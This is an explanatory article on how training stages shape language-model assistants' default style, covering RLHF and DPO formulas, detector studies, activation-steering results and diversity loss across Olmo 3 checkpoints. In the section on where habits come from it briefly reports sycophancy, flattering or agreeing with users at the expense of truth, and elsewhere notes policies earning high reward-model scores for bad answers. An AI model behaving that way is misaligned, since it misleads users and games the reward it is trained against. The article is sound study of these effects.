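# How Training Shapes a Language Model's Default Style: Lists, Hedging and Balanced Answers

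## How a language model is trained, and what counts as a default habit

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The program can write text of any length by choosing one token, adding it to the passage and repeating the computation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to answer a user's message rather than continue it.

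Language-model assistants tend to break answers into bulleted lists, soften claims with words like "may" or "generally", and lay out both sides of a dispute, often without being asked. These habits come from what each stage of training optimises. Pretraining, the first and usually by far the largest stage, produces a base model. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Post-training's share has grown since. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it at about 5 per cent for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and expects it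 to keep rising.

### Pretraining: many kinds of text at once

During pretraining the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, written θ) to lower the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss is large where the model gave the actual token a very low probability.

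A model minimises this loss by matching the proportions in its training text, not by putting all the probability on the likeliest token. Suppose that seven in ten documents continue a passage with one word and three in ten with another. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of this in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people believe a misconception, a developer wants the model to represent it, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers.

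What pretraining teaches, then, is a distribution over many kinds of text: forum posts, exam papers, recipes, legal notices, arguments between strangers. The prompt selects among them. As a simplification, one can write the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ as a sum over kinds of document $k$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

No model carries out this sum explicitly, but good prediction requires something like it, because the opening words make some kinds of document more likely than others and the model has to continue the text accordingly. Early users of GPT-3 relied on this property. One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print starts a numbered list of baby names with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third entry blank. Another introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that is helpful, creative, clever and very friendly. The base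 model could produce both lists and polite assistant replies, among thousands of other styles, but users had to write a prompt that called for the one they wanted.

Without that scene-setting, a base model may drift off topic or continue a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, and stopped. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests. Asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. The models were working as trained,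 since the loss rewards likely text and a question on the web often appears in a list of other questions. Likely text isn't necessarily helpful, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of post-training data, calls likelihood and helpfulness "largely orthogonal".

### Supervised fine-tuning: the same loss on fewer kinds of text

The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue training on them with the next-token loss, changing only two things. First, all the text now consists of requests followed by replies, with special markers to show where each begins and ends. Second, the loss usually counts only the tokens of the reply, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type. In terms of the sum above, SFT moves nearly all the weight onto a single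 $k$.

This takes effect quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's textbook, a small base model with about a billion parameters trains on human-written answers. At first it rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

A model's style depends on who wrote the examples it is trained on. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied answers for a set of about 13,000 training prompts. Their answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the contractors had made up and 88 for prompts from customers. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models, including GPT-4o. SFT treats every token in a reply as correct, so the model learns to produce a bullet point or a closing disclaimer just as it learns the fact that accompanies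 it. A model trained on another assistant's answers can therefore pick up that assistant's habits.

### Preferences and the reward model

Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one, which is the practical reason for using preference data. This data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a judge preferred. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a later chapter of the textbook, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and in some pairs both are wrong.

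To turn such labels into something a training run can use, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that long predates language models. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

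The probability that the judge prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores one point higher, the judge picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88 per cent. The developer trains the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

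For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. They agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' rankings, and these models predicted the other contractors' choices with 70 per cent accuracy, so the scores captured roughly what the contractors' preferences had in common.

This set-up affects style in two ways. Each answer gets a single score, rather than separate scores for accuracy, length, warmth and layout, so anything that sways raters affects that score. The formula also treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single scale. Suppose six in ten raters like a chatty opening line and four in ten strongly dislike it. The fitted scores then favour the chatty opening by about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 6/4), and the minority's dislike affects the scores only by reducing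 that advantage.

### RLHF: chasing the score on a leash

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it as a whole, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. SFT works towards one particular reply, token by token. RLHF has no fixed reply to copy, and it also lowers the odds of answers that score badly. The quantity it maximises is

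$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for its starting point, normally the model after SFT. The first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$ writes. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and rises as $\pi$ comes to favour answers that were rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty discourages $\pi$ from moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

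Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it trained on, so a language model whose output strays far from that text can get high scores for bad answers. Without the penalty, the language model could also collapse onto a single high-scoring reply and lose the variety it started with.

The problem has an exact solution, and it is the most useful formula for thinking about default style:

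$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e$ raised to the power of its reward divided by β. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

To find the best $\pi$, we divide the objective by β, flip its sign, and minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. That product does not sum to one, so we divide it by $Z(x)$ and subtract $\log Z(x)$ outside the logarithm to compensate. This leaves the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus a term that training cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best $\pi$ is $\pi^*$.

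For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the old odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the gap between their scores. Halving β squares that factor. This is how a mild preference among raters, such as one for lists, can become close to a rule in the output. An answer with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ still has zero probability afterwards. At its optimum, RLHF therefore reweights what the model could already write, which is one reason the earlier stages matter so much to the final style.

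Real training only approximates this. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so developers use step-by-step algorithms, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and stop when the results look good. The formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but not where any given model ended up.

### Two later methods

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form solution around to express the reward through the model's own probabilities: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only differences, the troublesome $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the preference pairs:

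$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_c - s_r)\big), \qquad s_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $s$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability from its starting value. The loss falls as training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so the same preferences in the data have the same influence. But because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one's falls further. According to Lambert, it is not well understood where the freed probability goes.

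*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), describes it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. If a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a script gives a reward of one if the answer contains 77 and zero if it doesn't. For code, the program must pass a set of tests. These rewards don't depend on anyone's taste in prose, so RLVR affects style mainly indirectly, such as by encouraging longer reasoning when that gets more sums right. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty at this stage because a correctness check is harder to fool than a reward model. Without the penalty, style can drift more freely. Some developers add small rewards for using a set format or staying in one language. RLVR is rarely the last part of training to affect style, though. DeepSeek R1's training,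 for instance, ended with a round that mixed verifiable problems with general preference rewards.

### What counts as a default habit

Take an everyday question: "Should I wash rice before cooking it?" Both replies below are invented for illustration. A base model might continue like this:

> My mum always did, but my flatmate says it's a waste of water. Also, does anyone know if you can freeze it afterwards? Thanks in advance. Re: Should I wash rice? Yes. Until the water runs clear. Re: Re: Should I wash rice? never bothered in 30 years mate

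An assistant might answer:

> It depends on the dish and on your preferences:
>
> - **For fluffy rice:** Rinsing removes surface starch, which generally keeps the grains separate.
> - **For risotto or rice pudding:** It's better not to rinse, because the starch helps make the dish creamy.
>
> Some cooks consider rinsing essential, while others find it makes little difference. If your rice is enriched, rinsing may also wash away some of the added vitamins.

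The user didn't ask for the bullets, the bold type, the words "generally" and "may", or the even-handed report on what cooks think. Each may be a default habit, meaning a feature of style that appears without being requested, and more often than in comparable human or base-model text. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, and a balanced answer sets out more than one position on a dispute without endorsing any.

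That definition depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". Human text is the obvious basis for comparison, but its style varies by genre, so an assistant's rate of list use means little until we know which genre it is being compared with. The forum regular who has cooked unwashed rice for 30 years uses no bullet points, while a cookery manual may use many.

Base-model text makes a more precise comparison, because the base model and the assistant share their pretraining and any difference must come from what followed. But the prompt also affects the comparison. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the time once Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an opening passage that put it into an instruction-following mode. Style comparisons are just as sensitive, because a base model writes lists if its prompt opens with one. Base models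 also don't always reflect raw web text, since developers often finish pretraining on a selection of higher-quality documents. In public chat products, the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation, can produce or suppress a habit without any training.

Whether users want a habit is a separate question from how common it is. A habit can be far more common in a model's writing than in human writing and still be what most people would choose. For example, someone following a recipe on a phone may well like bullet points.

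### Where habits come from

Some habits come from the training data, which include the pretraining text, the SFT examples and the answers that raters choose between. If both answers are bulleted lists, for example, a rater can't choose a paragraph. Song stresses that preference training works only on responses that have been sampled, so the source of those responses limits which behaviours can enter.

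Other habits come from what raters reward. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth) among the biases that pass from preference data into models. Raters may also prefer familiar wording, which is known as typicality bias. Increasingly, the rater is a language model. GPT-4 favours longer answers and answers resembling its own when used as a rater, so these preferences can spread to models from other developers.

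In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook, Lambert prints two answers that show the effect of preference training. Both respond to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" Tülu 3 70B after SFT wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the same model gave much the same content as a numbered list of five points, four bullets on applications and another numbered list of four challenges, nearly all with bold labels. This answer was also longer, even though the developers had used a version of DPO that controls for length. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs. But the two models share their pretraining and SFT, so the difference probably comes from preference training. Lambert explains the length by saying that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can feel more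 thorough or trustworthy on a quick reading, and that training matches the average preference.

The remaining source is what developers ask for on purpose, and here InstructGPT offers an early and slightly comic case. Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed the factors involved (the density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin) and went on to several possible outcomes, with complete obliteration at the end. The researchers thought it likely that the pumpkin would completely explode. (GPT-3, for its part, had answered that the cannonball would bounce off, pumpkins being strong magnets.)

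The developers had told their raters to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. They suspected that raters therefore tended to favour answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, all three sources contributed: the developers asked for humility, the raters applied that request in their own way, and the reward model generalised from the pairs it had to other questions, including the one about pumpkins. The developers offered this only as part of the explanation, and it remains a suspicion. They did not train a second model under different instructions to see whether the hedging went away, and they wrote that the effect of different instructions on a model's behaviour needed more study. The guidelines they gave raters for the final evaluations, rather than for training, discourage hedging in places. Under those guidelines, long or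 rambling answers count as unhelpful, and when a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

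## Base models and assistants continuing the same text

Comparing how a base model and its assistant version continue the same text can show what post-training does to style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for eight pairs of open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It uses 100 human-written openings, each 75 to 100 tokens long, from each of five genres: college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories from Reddit and opinion pieces from the blogging site Medium. Almost all the texts predate ChatGPT. Each opening had three continuations: the original author's, the base model's and the assistant's. To stop length from skewing the comparison, the researchers kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20 per cent of the human one's.

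The two models got different prompts. The base model received the opening itself, in most genres under a label such as "The following is an academic essay." The assistant received a chat message asking it to write an essay on the same topic, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the opening. Anand and colleagues did this because base models tend to mishandle chat instructions, while assistants given bare text tend to reply with lines like "Sure! Here is...". That's reasonable, but it means the models differed in their instructions as well as their training.

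### Overlap with older human text

The first measure is word-for-word overlap with a collection of about 600 billion tokens of web pages, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and news, nearly all from before 2023. For each word position $i$ in a continuation, the researchers found $\ell_i$, the length of the longest run of words starting there that also appears somewhere in the collection. Overlap density is the average over all $N$ positions:

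$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

A ten-word text that appears whole in the collection has matching runs of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which average to a density of 5.5. The researchers also computed coverage, the share of words that fall inside matching runs of at least ten words. On both measures, the human text ranked first, the base model second and the assistant last in every genre.

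| Genre | Density: human | Density: base | Density: assistant | Coverage: human | Coverage: base | Coverage: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
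| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |

The human scores need discounting because the collection includes material from some of the same sources as the test texts, such as the essay site IvyPanda. The base models' scores may need discounting too. A base model can sometimes reproduce part of a news article from its pretraining data, and here it was also given more of the original opening than the assistant was. In a 300-word continuation whose runs otherwise average five words, one copied 40-word passage raises the density by about two points, which is most of the gap between base and assistant in news. The averages can't separate such copying from a general tendency toward ordinary phrasing.

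The density gap between base and assistant is smallest, at a third of a word, for opinion pieces, where the collection has the least material from the same source. So the ordering is consistent, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on what the collection contains. A human writer with an unusual turn of phrase would also score low, so low overlap isn't a fault in itself.

### What the detectors flagged

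The second measure, which used AI-text detectors (programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage), gave a much larger difference. Pangram, a commercial detector and the most accurate of the seven in the study, flagged 98.5 per cent of the assistants' continuations and only 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent. Only Fast-DetectGPT went against the pattern, and it was also unreliable on human text.

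A good detector, then, does not flag text just because a machine wrote it. But Pangram's low flagging rate for base models doesn't show that they write like people, because of how the detector was trained. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes training it on human documents and on "mirrors" of them, which a language model wrote to match their content. Writing mirrors on request is a task for an assistant, and all eight models in the company's original benchmark were chat or instruct versions. Pangram, at least in its 2024 version, therefore learned to separate human text from assistant text. Base-model text is neither, so a low flagging rate shows only that it lacks the traits Pangram associates with assistants.

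More broadly, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), it remains unclear whether detectors with high benchmark scores recognise machine authorship or peculiarities of the datasets they learned from. This matters less for a study of style than for a teacher checking homework. Anand and colleagues use the detectors to measure how separable two styles are, and a detector that has learned "assistant style" is useful for that. But such a detector also makes the result partly circular, because it was built around assistant text and so finds more assistant style in text written by assistants.

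The researchers also selected which base-model continuations to use, filtering out degenerate ones (text that loops or falls apart) and having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the rest. They describe this as making the test conservative, since the assistants aren't compared with gibberish. The filtering could have narrowed or widened the gap, depending on how often the detectors flag broken text. If they tend to flag repetitive loops, filtering lowered the base models' rate. The 9.2 per cent figure describes the better base-model output, not unfiltered output.

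To control for the mismatched prompts, Anand and colleagues gave three assistants the same raw-text prompts as their base models. The assistants' flagging rates were still higher, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. So post-training changes how these models write even outside a chat. For Qwen, though, much of the style seems to depend on the chat setting.

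The flagging rates are evidence that assistants from different developers share a recognisable manner which their base models mostly lack. We need separate evidence to tell how much of that manner consists of lists, hedges or balanced answers, because a flag doesn't show which features of a text triggered it. Emi and Spero standardised the spacing and quotation marks in their benchmark and removed emojis, so that detectors couldn't rely on formatting, and Pangram still reached 99 per cent accuracy. An assistant could presumably give up bulleted lists, or stop hedging, and remain just as detectable.

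### One direction in the activations

Anand and colleagues also looked for the difference inside the models. Each layer of a language model turns the passage so far into long lists of numbers, called activations. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The difference between the average point for the assistant's writing and the average point for the base model's writing then has a length and a direction.

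That single direction accounted for much of the style in most of the 11 assistants in this part of the study. When the researchers suppressed it, Pangram's flagging rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of them. Suppressing random directions in four of the models changed the rate by less than two points. Suppressing the original direction also made the writing plainer. In one text, a description of a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds" became "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." An opinion piece about start-up finances kept its argument but lost its section heading and its rhetorical question.

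The rate fell less in four assistants, by 36 points in Mistral 7B, by 10 in the smallest Qwen model, and by only about 6 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tülu 3 8B, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Pangram had flagged at least 95 per cent of the text from all four, so they have the style as much as the others do. Tülu 3 8B shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rate fell by 73 points, so the difference must come from how the two developers did post-training. In some assistants, apparently no single direction accounts for the style, or this method can't find one that does.

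Even where the method works, the direction reflects more than style. It is a difference between averages, and the assistants were answering chat requests while the base models were continuing documents, so it could reflect any difference between those activities. It also reflects writing quality. Suppressing the direction lowered the assistants' fluency scores, which Claude assigned on a five-point scale, by an average of 0.76 points, nearly half of their 1.69-point lead over the base models. It also made one essay on Chinese cultural values ungrammatical.

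### Selecting a style or creating one

A style that is rare in a base model's output can become nearly universal after post-training, which might only change how likely the model is to produce each kind of text it could already write. This is roughly the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable assistant with just 1,000 examples. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use with users.

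*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At every token, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. That token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. Lower-ranked tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Remember", "Thank", "cannot", or the "1" that opens a numbered list. The facts in the answers came largely from positions where the two models agreed.

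This can be reconciled with flagging rates of 9 and 98 per cent because the base models were given different text to continue. Lin and colleagues gave theirs the assistant's own preceding words at each step, while Anand and colleagues gave theirs only human writing. Once an answer has begun "Here are some", a list is the likely continuation for either a base model or an assistant. A different choice at one token in 13 can redirect a whole answer, especially near the start, where Lin and colleagues found the largest differences. Comparing rankings also misses differences in probability. Two models can rank the same token first when one gives it a probability of 30 per cent and the other 95, and they will then write quite differently when sampled.

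Lin and colleagues then tried to get the assistant's behaviour from the base model without any training. Their prompt, called URIAL, consists of general instructions and three sample answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT models scored the answers out of five, and Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official assistant version. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly higher than its assistant version, while Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower. But the sample answers already contain the habits at issue, since they restate the question in an engaging way, work through numbered points and end with a friendly summary. The result therefore shows that a base model can keep up this style after seeing it, but doesn't show that the model would adopt the style without being prompted to.

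Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test that includes follow-up questions. The official assistants had the higher average in all nine pairs, often by a wide margin. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 out of ten with the prompt, against 8.99 for the assistant, and 5.04 against 9.03 on follow-up questions. These results are strong evidence that a short prompt can't replace post-training, but weaker evidence about style, because MT-Bench measures answer quality.

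Other results from the same study support the idea that the samples mainly convey a manner of answering. With the questions deleted and only the sample answers left, Mistral 7B scored 6.94 on first questions, close to its 6.99 with the full prompt. When the researchers paired the questions with answers to quite different kinds of task, the score fell to 4.13. Even with no samples, the model scored 6.61 if it always picked its most likely token and was penalised for repetition. Some of what looks like assistant behaviour therefore comes from a base model picking its most likely words. Anand and colleagues let both models sample more freely, which may have widened the gap they measured.

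Balanced answers allow a more specific test of the selection view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short controversial questions to Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The base model mostly answered yes or no, in 37 words on average. The chat version presented both sides much more often and averaged 412 words. Lake and colleagues found that one chat answer often covered the useful points that the base model had spread over several attempts. On this account, much of the diversity survives post-training but appears within a single answer.

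They then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat version's answers, measuring success by the share of word stems in common. The closest of five attempts scored 0.31 on the controversial questions, while two answers by the chat version to the same question scored 0.36 against each other. On a set of 50 open-ended questions, the figures were 0.33 and 0.34. So the base model can produce answers about as similar to the chat version's as two of the chat version's own answers are to each other. However, the most successful prompts included a summary of the answer to be matched, so although the base model could produce a similar answer, the prompt supplied much of the content.

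The dispute over the hypothesis is partly about what it means. Critics including Lambert took it to mean that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance, and pointed out that on many tasks it doesn't. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced the vague wording with a measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes this program much shorter for many hard tasks. Adding 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the base model of OLMo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on school mathematics problems. For following instructions, the best scores took more than a megabyte. The critics' objection doesn't apply to this version of the hypothesis, which allows the last few points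 of performance to require a much longer program, though none of the tasks measured style.

The most direct sign of selection comes from outputs much simpler than prose, such as random numbers and dice rolls. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models 15 such tasks, each with 100 different wordings. The numbers the base models produced most often changed a great deal with the wording. After fine-tuning, every wording produced nearly the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the wordings. For open-ended requests, such as a one-word metaphor for time, the researchers could not find a matching distribution in the base model. Ordinary prose is even more open-ended, so it is unknown whether an assistant's prose style matches one in its base model as closely.

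The training method also doesn't guarantee that an assistant's style already exists in the base model. The ideal RLHF solution only reweights answers the model could already give, but fine-tuning on examples isn't restricted in this way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that sufficiently good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Even if every assistant style does exist in the base model, the hypothesis doesn't predict which one post-training will select.

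*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also complicates the word "superficial". It compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers using the models' activations could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' own answers often reversed them. Post-training largely preserved what the models represented about the text and changed how they turned it into an answer, much as the hypothesis would suggest. But in the two models with published intermediate versions, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, so post-training had done more than adjust the last steps before output. Because the models were judging texts rather than writing them, this is only indirect evidence about style.

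## Olmo 3: which training stage narrows the answers

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant doesn't show what each stage of post-training contributes. That requires the versions in between, which most developers never release. The Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3, together with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters, to trace where a model's answers to the same prompt begin to resemble one another. This matters for default style because a model whose answers vary little will show the same habits nearly every time.

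### Three routes from one base model

One of the 13 is the base model, and the other 12 were trained from it by three routes. The Think route produces a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The route consists of SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. Two other reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, were the "teachers" that wrote the working and answers used in SFT.

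The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples leave out the written reasoning and come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its SFT also starts from the Think SFT model rather than the base model, which complicates the comparison.

The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six models differ in what earned a reward (maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture) and in how long they trained.

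Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. Each model answered each prompt 16 times. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning before measuring, so the results for those models describe only the final answers.

### Measuring the spread of sixteen answers

Their main measure relies on a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The list gives a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is one when they coincide and near zero when the texts have little in common. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

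$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction for answer $i$, and $K$ is 16, which makes 120 pairs. Sixteen identical answers would score zero. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the base model scored 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11. The researchers also converted the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 to 16. This number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8.

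### Where the diversity goes

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT. The Instruct row is easy to misread because that route starts from Think's SFT model, whose diversity had already fallen to 38 per cent of the base level. Instruct's SFT then raised it to 62 per cent, so the 38 per cent loss shown for Instruct is a large fall followed by a partial recovery. SFT narrowed the answers once and widened them once with the same loss function, which is the study's best evidence that the method alone doesn't decide the outcome.

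DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4. Think had less diversity left to lose, but that explains only part of the gap, since DPO removed more than a third of what Instruct had left and about a tenth of what Think had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers have converged, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little difference between them to reinforce. That's plausible, but Instruct and Think were also trained on different preference pairs, and the study didn't test either model with the other's pairs.

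The narrowing also came at different stages for different tasks, which the averages hide. On algebra, geometry, predicting what code will output and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), Instruct was only 8 to 10 per cent below the base model after SFT, then lost another 42 to 63 per cent at DPO. On the four tasks closest to ordinary chat (everyday instructions, requests from real users, stories and questions about values), it was already 47 to 65 per cent below the base model after SFT and lost only another 2 to 15 per cent at DPO. So on both routes, SFT had already produced most of the narrowing for the requests where users are most likely to meet an unwanted list or disclaimer.

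RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, partly because it stayed close to the base model in other ways. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories 97 per cent of the time. Skipping SFT did not always protect diversity, since three of the six RL-Zero models lost 44 to 51 per cent on the everyday instructions.

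### Two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the composition of the data. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its examples. If two models wrote those examples, the answers cover a narrow range, and a model that learns them well will cover the same range.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) suggests that the range was narrower still for any one kind of prompt. QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers on maths, code and precise instructions, while DeepSeek R1 wrote those for general chat and safety, so Think in effect learned to answer ordinary chat questions from one model. About a third of the examples were maths problems from a single collection. Each of these problems could appear 16 times with different solutions, which adds only the variety within one model's output.

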